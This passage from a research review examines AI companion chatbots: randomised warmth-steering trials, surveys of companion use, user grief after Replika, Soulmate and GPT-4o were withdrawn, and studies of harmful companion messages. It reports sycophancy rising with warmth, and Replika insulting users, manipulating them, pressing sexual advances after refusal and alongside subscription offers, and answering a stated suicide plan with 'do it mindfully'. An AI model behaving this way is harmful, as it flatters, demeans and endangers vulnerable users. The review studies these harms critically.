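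3. They trained a single list of numbers, the steering vector, to be added to the activations at one layer in the middle of the model. Adding it makes the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes the avoiding replies more likely.
4. In the trials, they multiplied the vector by a chosen number, λ (lambda), before adding it:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

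The researchers used five values of λ: −1 (cold and formal), −0.5, 0 (the model's usual behavior), 0.5 and 1 (very warm). The model was Llama 3.1, which Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. A preliminary study with 297 people confirmed that conversations seemed steadily more sociable and personal as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

The steered model also largely kept its style when simulated users told it to change. It shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points. However, the steered model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89% as λ increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used. People who received a warmer chatbot therefore also received a more flattering one, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and flattery.

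### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered more questions a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomised how warm the chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether people discussed their emotional lives or British government policy.

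The trials drew on a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can get less pleasure from cigarettes than he used to and still crave them as much as ever. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, which they assessed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

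The table shows the average difference between people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above 0) and people who used a relationship-avoiding one (λ below 0) in the month-long trial. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no reliable difference) |
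| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI is really conscious and has feelings | +4.9 |

In the first conversation, the warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the lead had shrunk to 4, because people had tired a little of the warm models and grown a little fonder of the cold ones. Separation distress rose in every group by about two points a week, and faster with warmer models, though much of the rise came in the last week, when people knew that the conversations were about to end. People also felt less understood as the month went on, whereas good friends usually come to understand each other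 better even as the early excitement wears off.

Developers who train companions using people's ratings of single conversations, as is common, will therefore overestimate how long users keep enjoying a chatbot that acts like a devoted friend.

The researchers also looked for attachment in people's behavior. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points versus 36).

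Some of the people who said goodbye were probably just being polite, as people often are to machines. Kirk and colleagues therefore compared the two trials and found that the odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. Doubling the odds would raise a share of 28% to about 44%, which is less than double. The researchers didn't randomise people between the trials, so the comparison is only suggestive.

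Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models but also fairly common with the coldest one, so warm and cold models did not differ reliably on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models. A cold reply to a friendly goodbye is a mild rejection, and it is about the closest thing to emotional harm in any of these trials.

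The effects of warmth are also evidence against the claim that any harm comes from a user's prior condition. The researchers assigned the models at random, so the groups should have been about equally lonely, depressed and prone to attachment at the start. Those traits can't explain why the people with warmer models were sadder to stop. The chatbot's manner of writing caused the six-point difference in sadness, though a difference of that size is not an injury.

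A month of chatting with a warm model also made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, although most still did not believe it. A single session had no such effect. Users' knowledge that they are talking to a program may therefore protect them less after a month of replies that imply the opposite.

### Moderate warmth and well-being

Engagement, separation distress and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at or near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment. People seem to find a chatbot off-putting when it gushes or claims to have lived a human life. This is reassuring about the most extreme personas, but less so about ordinary products. When Kirk and colleagues had another AI model score 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 scored the equivalent of λ = 0.28. None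 of these models had a companion persona, so a dedicated companion app could easily be closer to the peak.

The researchers measured well-being with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact. After a month, emotional health did not differ between people who used warm models and people who used cold ones. The estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect. Social health did not reliably differ either. Warm models put people in a slightly better mood straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

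People who discussed their feelings every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their feelings were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were a little better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings may be missing out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. This interpretation also relies on comparing two trials, and nobody was randomised between them.

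### The number needed to harm

Averages can hide people who react badly. Kirk and colleagues checked whether each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot had risen or fallen over the month. Both rose for 45% of people and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treated as a sign that dependency might be forming.

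They then calculated a figure from medical statistics called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with exposure − share affected without it)

There was one extra person with the dependency pattern for every 23 people who had a warm model rather than a cold one, or roughly 4.3 in every 100. The published figures imply that about 25% of people with warm models showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. Among people who discussed their feelings with a warm model, which is closest to real companionship, there was one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a cold model, or about 9 in every 100.

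In this formula, "harm" means only that liking trended down while sadness at stopping trended up, however slightly. It is not a diagnosis. A man whose liking fell from 71 to 70 while his sadness at stopping rose from 10 to 12 could be put in the same category as someone who was struggling.

The pattern also requires liking to fall, and people liked the warm models more at the start, so their liking had further to fall. Some of the 4.3 extra people may therefore have shown the pattern because the novelty wore off, without having become any more attached than people with cold models. The statistical test also only just passed the usual threshold, so the true number needed to harm could be around 12, or so large that the effect hardly matters. The result for warmth and emotional conversation together is firmer.

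### Trials that found little or no harm

Guingrich and Graziano ran one of the few trials that compared a commercial companion app with a non-AI activity. They asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the word-game players did, but the difference had disappeared by the last day.

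When the researchers followed up four weeks after the trial ended, 22% of the Replika group had kept using the app, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. So Replika was less habit-forming than word games for people who had not gone looking for a companion, but this doesn't show how hard it is for a devoted user to stop. The trial was also small, with fewer than 80 people in each group, so it would usually miss any difference below about 0.3 standard deviations. The effects on loneliness and well-being in the two month-long trials were far smaller than that.

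Guingrich and Graziano also divided the Replika users into a more and a less vulnerable group, based on traits such as mental health, loneliness and self-esteem. The more vulnerable users did not report a greater impact on their social lives than the others. This is slight evidence against the idea that only vulnerable people respond to companions, but the group had only 31 people. Users who thought of Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects, which they mostly considered good. They may have been right, although their scores on a separate measure of social health did not support this.

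The same paper describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025) with 149 people. Some talked to a general assistant such as ChatGPT about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day, and the rest used AI and the internet as they normally would. Over the five weeks, attachment to the chatbot increased in the first group, but dependency did not.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports a two-week trial at the University of British Columbia (UBC) with 296 first-semester students. The researchers assigned each student to one daily activity: texting a randomly chosen first-year student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end. Sam reduced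 loneliness no more than the journal did, even though it expressed more empathy than the human partners. Students felt less negative after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal, and the researchers stress that they found no sign that Sam made anyone lonelier.

Li attributes this to people's need to give support as well, which a chatbot offers no real chance to do. The students reciprocated more often when texting a person. If Li is right, a company could try to make a companion more satisfying by having it appear to need the user. De Freitas argues that pleas such as "I exist solely for you" already exploit people's wish to care for others, and predicts they will hold attached users more strongly than new ones. No trial has tested this.

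De Freitas also has doubts about the comparison with Sam. The students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also introduce someone to other people. He cites a more favourable six-week trial, in which college students with a companion designed for wellness became less lonely and felt closer to their university than those without it. That trial compared the companion with no intervention, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in something that promised to help.

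### Why the results differ

The trials seem to conflict mainly because they measured different things at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the UBC researchers asked after two weeks. Both results can be right if a chat lifts someone's mood for an evening but doesn't change their social life. In an interview with 404 Media, Li agreed that people feel less lonely right after talking to a chatbot, and her colleague Dunnigan Folk suggested that chatbots might be "social junk food".

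The comparison group matters as much as the timing. A chatbot did better than sitting alone, about as well as word games or a journal, and worse than two weeks of texting a fellow student. A housebound widower who would otherwise spend the evening alone may therefore benefit from the same companion that leaves a student worse off if she talks to it instead of her classmates. The UBC researchers suggest that companions could be more valuable to isolated older people than to students.

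Someone can also become attached to a chatbot, and be a little sad to lose it, without any change in well-being. The trials stopped after a few weeks, so they can't show whether the attachment turns into something worse. Researchers who follow people for longer have had to give up random assignment. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one such study, a year-long survey of 2,000 adults.

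The trials also tested a mild version of companionship. Researchers paid volunteers to talk for 5 to 15 minutes a day, whereas the chief executive of Character.AI has put that app's average at 80 minutes. Most volunteers used a general assistant or a chatbot that the researchers had configured, and hardly any had chosen a companion because they were unhappy. Kirk and colleagues gave every participant a button for reporting harm, but people pressed it only for technical problems. No trial instructed a chatbot to belittle its users, threaten them or beg them to stay. Finding no average harm is therefore reassuring about a few minutes a day with a polite chatbot, but it is little evidence about the effects of spending every night with a possessive one.

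## Surveys, long follow-ups and the loss of a companion

Surveys can reach people who chose to use an AI companion and have talked to it for years, whereas the trials paid volunteers to chat for a few minutes a day. Surveys can also show how common such people are. But researchers don't assign survey respondents to use a companion or go without one, so a link between use and loneliness could arise because use makes people lonelier or because lonelier people use companions more.

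### How many people use companions

Before their month-long trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked the 2,028 British adults taking part about their past use of AI. A third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. The sample was representative of the UK census, but all participants had signed up to talk to a chatbot for a month, so it probably included too few people who avoid AI.

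*UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults about what they use language models for. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (Elon University, 2026) covers American adults. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, November 2026) reports the results of a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey of American teenagers published in 2025 by Common Sense Media, a non-profit concerned with children and technology.

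| People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UK adults (Kirk and colleagues) | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| The same adults | The same uses, every week | 8% |
| The same adults | The same uses, every day | 4% |
| UK adults who regularly use language models (Oxford Internet Institute) | Personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems | 31% |
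| US adults who use the internet (Elon University) | Significant emotional or social dealings with AI | 27% |
| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gallup, in Gault) | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| The same young people | Asking AI for advice | 68% |
| US teenagers (Common Sense Media, in Zhang and colleagues) | Ever having used an AI companion | About 75% |
| The same teenagers | Using one at least a few times a month | Over 50% |

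The figures range from 4% to 75%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. "Ever having used" a companion includes teenagers who tried one once. The Gallup figure doubles if asking for advice counts as companionship. The Oxford percentage is similar to the one from Kirk and colleagues, but it excludes people who rarely or never use a language model, so the share of all adults must be lower. The figure for daily use is probably the most relevant to most of the harms in question, since someone who has tried a companion only twice has had little chance to become dependent on it.

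Surveys that ask only about Replika or Character.AI miss most of the people who turn to AI for comfort. Kirk and colleagues found that 68% had used a general assistant for company or support, and only 5% had used a product designed for it. These appear to be percentages of the people who had used AI in this way, so fewer than 2% of British adults would have used a dedicated companion app.

The Gallup results also show that most young people who used AI as a companion had a strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all the young people surveyed had at least one, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship used a companion, nearly four-fifths of companion users would have a strong friendship. Many users were also lukewarm about their AI friends. In most countries, the most common rating of the relationship was a middling one. Almost half of the Australians with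 an AI friend rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

Those who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Researchers need to survey the same people more than once to separate these possibilities.

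### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All were established users who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters.

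The researchers measured how large a part chatting played in people's daily lives, how much they used the characters for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. They also gave people a well-being questionnaire covering life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, belonging and support from others.

People who chatted intensively at the start were likely to do so a year later, and by then they also used the characters more for companionship and confided in them more. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. So a chatbot that someone first opened for entertainment can become a companion. But 108 of the 439 established users had stopped altogether, and less intensive users were more likely to stop.

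The researchers then tested the displacement hypothesis, the idea that time with a companion replaces time with other people that would have done the user more good. Suppose a man starts talking to a character in the evenings. A year later he still does, but he has given up his Thursday pub quiz and is less happy because he misses his friends. For this to happen on a large scale, early use has to continue, continued use has to reduce time with other people, and losing that time has to lower well-being.

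The survey found associations that fit each step. At the second survey, a user who chatted one standard deviation more intensively than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. Each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations of extra well-being. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association, the part of the link between chatting and well-being that runs through time with people:

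indirect association = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

An effect of that size is tiny. If well-being scores follow a bell curve, it would move a user from the 50th percentile to just above the 49th. The effects for companionship and self-disclosure were about the same size.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't really support their claim that lower in-person interaction mainly explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, the association after accounting for time with people was −0.06, three times as large as the indirect association through time with people. The −0.06 was not statistically significant, which means only that the study could not distinguish it from zero. If both estimates are taken at face value, time with people accounts for about a quarter of the link.

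Heavy use at the start also did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. After the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and for use at the second survey, the remaining association was about −0.03, which could easily be due to chance. They did find an indirect association, in which early use predicted continued use and continued use was linked to lower well-being, but it was also only −0.02 to −0.03.

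This matters because the second survey measured continued use, time with people and well-being at the same time. As in the month-long ChatGPT trial, something else could have caused all three. A user who became depressed might chat more and see less of her friends, and her answers would look like those of the man who gave up his quiz. The researchers also didn't ask about time with people in the first survey, so they can't tell whether anyone's social life had shrunk, which is what displacement means. People who saw few friends at the second survey may have seen just as few a year earlier.

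The study also lost 62.9% of its participants. Most had left Prolific, which is less worrying than leaving because of the app's effects on them. But compared with those who dropped out, the people who came back had lower well-being at the start, were more often single and had used the app less intensively, so the study lost many of the heavy users whose data mattered most. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating how likely each person was to return, which corrects only for differences they had measured or could model.

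### Whether loneliness or use comes first

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed people four times over a year instead of twice, so they could look at whether loneliness or turning to AI for companionship tended to come first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that the sample included 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia, of whom 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% had used chatbots for social purposes, which included regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions.

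People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both links are causal, they could form a loop in which a lonely person uses a chatbot, becomes somewhat lonelier and uses it more.

The second link is less certain than the first. It appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict feeling less connected. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn suggests that social connection is part of a person's more stable self-image, so a chatbot would barely change it within months. That is plausible, but a single question is also a noisier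 measure than a set of questions, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

They also asked about major events such as moving house, a breakup or the birth of a child, because such events could make someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to a chatbot. A breakup was followed by weaker feelings of connection but not by more chatbot use, which makes this explanation less likely. Less visible troubles could still have the same effect. For example, a man whose marriage is slowly getting worse may ask a chatbot for advice long before he has a breakup to report.

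*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 people a year after the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which had found more attachment but no more dependency. They answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with the rest of their lives. Those who had been more strongly motivated to use AI at the end of the trial, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use. People's reasons for using AI explained more of their problematic use than how often they used it, and using it to manage feelings was the main warning sign.

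Loneliness and mental health before the trial did not reliably predict who would have problems. This is some evidence against the claim that harm comes from a user's prior condition, though a study of 114 people could have missed a moderate effect. The finding about feelings is also weakened by the questionnaire that Suh and colleagues adapted, which counts using a chatbot to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use. People who use AI to manage their feelings will therefore tend to score higher, even if they are coping well.

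Surveys disagree about whether companion users are worse off. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. By contrast, an earlier survey from the same Stanford laboratory found that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Differences in culture, products or questions might explain the conflict. It could also arise if companions help some lonely people but take up time that others would have spent with friends.

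The more hopeful possibility is that a chatbot gives a lonely person support they would otherwise lack, which researchers call compensation. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* proposes that compensation and harm could occur together, if a chatbot reassures a shy student but its undemanding company makes talking to people feel more uncomfortable. The average effect could then be near zero because substantial benefits and harms cancel out.

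In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Some had come to use them more, some had settled into a steady routine, and others had drifted away. One described waking at night, unable to tell an asthma attack from an anxiety attack, when it was too late to call a friend or therapist, and said it helped to talk it through with the companion. Another, recently divorced, met over a hundred people a day at work but missed deeper conversation. At those moments, the companion was not obviously replacing another person for either user. But Eom and Renner recruited only from Reddit forums about AI companions, where people who regret using one are less likely to be found.

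### Four withdrawals

When a company changes or withdraws a companion, it ends many relationships at once, for reasons unrelated to how any particular user is doing. Researchers call this a natural experiment, because circumstances rather than people's own choices determine who is affected. It could be a good test of displacement, the idea that companions replace human company. If they do, users who lose one should start to see more of other people once the first distress has passed. If the companion instead provided company they would not otherwise have had, they should stay lonelier than they were with it.

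To test that, researchers would need to question the same people before and after the loss, along with similar people who had not lost a companion. Studies of the withdrawals have relied mainly on what users wrote or said about the experience, so they describe the immediate reaction much better than its consequences.

The first large case involved Replika. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred the app from using people's data, citing risks to children and to emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, Replika's characters stopped taking part in erotic role-play, which the company had promoted with sexually suggestive advertisements. In March the company restored the role-play for people who had joined before February. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, summarises a case study in which users treated the change as equivalent to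 their companion's death and expressed grief and betrayal. A study of grief offers little evidence about users who were relieved, and some had good reason to welcome the change because they had complained of unwanted sexual advances from Replika.

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down in 2023. The communication researcher Jaime Banks studied how its users understood the loss. According to Lai's description of the findings, users spoke of deletion, departure or death, and how they coped depended on what they thought the companion was. Those who thought its personality could exist anywhere might try to "reincarnate" it by describing it to a chatbot on another service, but for those who saw it as inseparable from the app, the loss was permanent. The study looked in depth at people who had something to say about the closure, so it can't show how many users deleted the app and forgot about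 it.

The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, which many people used for company although OpenAI sold it as part of a general assistant. Wu (2026) gives the dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

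Lai collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers read them all. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote, "I lost Solace today", apparently using a name for the companion. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others were mainly angry that nobody had asked them, including one who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to".

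These percentages describe posts, not people. Only 381 accounts wrote all 1,482 posts, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. People also write posts for an audience, and those campaigning to change a company's mind have a reason to use strong language. Most importantly, a search for a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o will find hardly anyone who was indifferent to its removal or glad of it. The sample can show that some people grieved and what they said they had lost, but not how common grief was.

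Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, covering both GPT-4o's first removal and its final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into categories. Users' reasons for wanting to keep GPT-4o included the relationship they had built through long use, as well as doubts about whether its replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Wu searched for the same hashtag, so this collection still has the main problem despite its size.

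Many users called the newer models "cold" or "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims by comparing generations of the model and concluded that empathy was not what had changed. If that is right, the users may have been missing something more specific, such as a familiar turn of phrase. People with AI partners do notice such small changes. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for them, found complaints about a companion's personality drifting, even without a change of version, in 22% of discussions about models. "He feels kinda...different?" one user wrote of a companion after some time away.

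Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for users under 18, which took effect in November 2025 while the company faced lawsuits from parents, could have been the most informative of the four. Because the rule depended on age, researchers could have compared 17-year-olds who lost their companions with similar 18-year-olds who kept theirs, tracking loneliness, sleep and time with friends over the following months. Zhang and colleagues were carrying out their second survey at the time, but they had recruited only adults. The studies of Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o can't replace this comparison, because a teenager who sees school friends every day may react differently from an adult who lives alone. Some teenagers may also have got round the rule by lying about their age or moving to another app, and researchers would have to count them before concluding anything about the effects of losing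 a companion.

### What the grief is evidence of

People grieve for things that were good for them. A widow's grief does not suggest that her marriage harmed her, and a user's grief for a companion might likewise show only how much it had helped. In one of the posts that Lai collected, a user called GPT-4o "my safe haven". If it was, removing it took away something valuable, and the user's grief counts in favour of companions.

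But people can also miss something that was doing them little good. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew sadder about the week's conversations ending even as they felt less understood by the chatbot. OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", and it had earlier withdrawn a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. Some of the warmth users missed may therefore have been sycophancy. However, OpenAI had an interest in describing its new product as healthier, and we can't tell from a user's distress whether her reliance was unhealthy.

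A company's decision to withdraw a companion can itself cause harm, even if the companion was good for its users. Lai argues that taking away people's choice was a key catalyst because it turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Posts describing a forced change were more likely to use the language of rights, but this association between two kinds of wording in the same posts doesn't establish that a gentler withdrawal would have caused less grief. Still, OpenAI undid much of what people were protesting about by giving them back the option to use GPT-4o, which would not have worked if their complaint had been about what GPT-4o had written to them.

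The Replika case comes closest to harm from words alone. Soulmate's users lost a companion that stopped replying, whereas Replika's kept replying but turned down advances it had welcomed the week before. To someone who thought of it as a partner, those replies were a rejection, whatever the company's reasons. The same refusal would probably have hurt much less from a chatbot that had never been affectionate, because the pain came from the contrast with months of earlier messages. The company was responsible for both the earlier messages and the refusals.

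The test from Knox and colleagues, which asks whether a person is worse off than she would otherwise have been, helps to separate these explanations. A grieving user is worse off than if she had kept her companion, because the company withdrew it. She may also be worse off than if she had been given time to prepare, because the withdrawal was abrupt. And she may be worse off than if the companion had never claimed to love or need her, because she might then have had less to lose. All three can be true of the same person, but only the last is a harm done by the companion's words. Posts written after a withdrawal can't show how attached she would have been to a less effusive companion. The randomised evidence is more direct, because warmer models did make people slightly sadder to stop using them.

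Grief is also evidence that attached users lose something when they close the app. Many of the people who protested had other chatbots available, including a newer one in the same window, but did not see them as replacements. The 108 people who had stopped using chatbots by Zhang and colleagues' second survey show that not everyone experiences this loss.

Companies could reduce the harm of ending a companion without first settling whether it was good for people. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) examined discussions in five Reddit communities and found that users' experience depended partly on who had ended the relationship, how final the loss seemed, and whether they thought of the companion as separate from the company's software. The paper draws on the idea of ambiguous loss, which psychologists apply to cases such as a missing relative, where the family can't be sure there is anything to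 mourn. Users are in a similar position when a companion keeps its name but no longer sounds the same. The paper recommends a clear ending that directs the user towards other people, and reports that no major platform had deliberately designed one. OpenAI's two weeks' notice in 2026 at least gave people time to say goodbye. Comparing the reaction with the one in August 2025 would not show whether the notice helped, because by February the users who cared least had had six months to move on.

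## What companions say in real conversations

Researchers have collected screenshots, app reviews and chat logs to learn what companion chatbots write to people. Surveys and posts about discontinued companions show how people feel about their chatbots but rarely include the chatbots' messages. The collected records contain many comforting messages, along with some crueller than an ethics committee would allow in an experiment. People chose to share most of these records, so they are better evidence of the kinds of messages companions send than of their frequency.

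### Harmful replies in Replika screenshots

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, studied six years of posts, up to March 2023, from a Reddit community of Replika users. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed Character.AI users.) They used software to read the text in the screenshots, which gave them 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 users, each with the comment the user had posted alongside it.

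Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts and defined 13 harmful behaviours, which they grouped into six categories. GPT-4o then sorted the rest. Its agreement with the researchers on the first 2,000 was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Of all the excerpts, 10,371 (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour. The researchers had found it in 454 of their 2,000 (22.7%), so GPT-4o probably applied the categories more loosely than they did.

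| Category | Share of harmful instances | Behaviours included |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances and other sexual misconduct (16.3%), antisocial acts such as theft (10%), physical aggression (8%) |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard for the user's feelings (13.2%), control (6.2%), manipulation (3.5%), infidelity (3%) |
| False information | 18.7% | Errors about the world and misleading claims about itself |
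| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults and belittling remarks (6.4%), bigoted opinions (3%) |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of drugs and heavy drinking (4.5%) or of self-harm and suicide (2.9%) |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Spying on people, or claiming to |

Some of these messages have little to do with emotional harm, such as Replika telling one user that the French Open was a golf tournament. But the insults are what this report calls humiliation. When a user asked Replika what it had learned about them, it answered, "You're a failure," and it told another user, "You can't even get a girlfriend."

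Disregard was about twice as common as verbal abuse. When one parent wrote that their daughter was being bullied, Replika replied that it was Monday and time to go back to work. The program had probably lost track of the conversation, but the parent was furious. The reply was wounding in the sense used here, even though it contained no insult.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted harmful exchanges by who introduced the harmful behaviour and whether Replika took part in it directly. This gave them four roles:

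- As a perpetrator, Replika introduces the behaviour and carries it out. It told one user, "You're really not good at anything."
- As an instigator, it introduces the behaviour and encourages the user or makes it seem normal. In one chat it brought up substance use itself and added, "I like to smoke."
- As a facilitator, it helps with or joins in something the user has introduced. When a user wanted to drink excessively, it replied, "It would be my pleasure to help you."
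- As an enabler, it approves of what the user has introduced or fails to object. When a user revealed a plan to die the next day, it advised them to "do it mindfully".

Anyone can recognise the perpetrator's insult from the message alone. The enabler's advice is dangerous only because of what the user had just written, so a filter that searches replies for hostile language would miss it.

### Why these shares are not rates of harm

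Sexual misconduct by Replika makes up 16% of the harmful instances in the table and 4.7% of all the excerpts. Neither figure is a rate per conversation, because users chose which conversations to post, and people are more likely to post a shocking reply than a dull one.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let h be the true share of conversations that contain harmful behaviour, and let k be how many times likelier users are to post such a conversation than any other:

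share of posted conversations that are harmful = (h × k) / (h × k + 1 − h)

If 1% of conversations were harmful and users were 41 times more likely to post them than harmless ones, harmful conversations would make up 29% of the posts. If 10% were harmful and users were just under four times more likely to post them, their share of posts would be about the same. The Reddit data can't distinguish between these cases.

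Users may also hold some conversations back. They might share a screenshot of a companion suggesting a bank robbery because they find it funny, but not one of a companion mocking their body. Other users provoked the replies, as in a popular challenge where they gave Replika an imaginary gun or knife to see what it would do. This must have added to the violence in the data.

The researchers counted potential harm as well as cases where users reported distress, so the table doesn't show how many people were hurt. The app also ran on much weaker models than today's. But the excerpts do show that a companion sold as supportive sent its users messages of all these kinds. About 70% of the excerpts users chose to share contained no harmful behaviour.

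### Sexual advances that users refused

App reviews also come only from people who chose to write them, but they show what users disliked enough to complain about. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) began with 154,315 English reviews of Replika posted on the Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. The researchers removed very short and very long reviews and used a program to pick out 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and rejected 240, which left 800.

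Those 800 are 2.3% of the negative reviews. The true number of complaints is probably higher, because the researchers did not check all the reviews that GPT-3.5 had not selected, and dropping the long reviews may have removed some of the most detailed accounts. However, about two-thirds of the Replika reviews of usable length were not negative.

The researchers then sorted the complaints by what had happened, and a review could fall into more than one group:

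| What reviewers described | Number of reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances followed by an offer to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Safety settings or commands that failed | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
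| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to tell | 317 | 39.6% |

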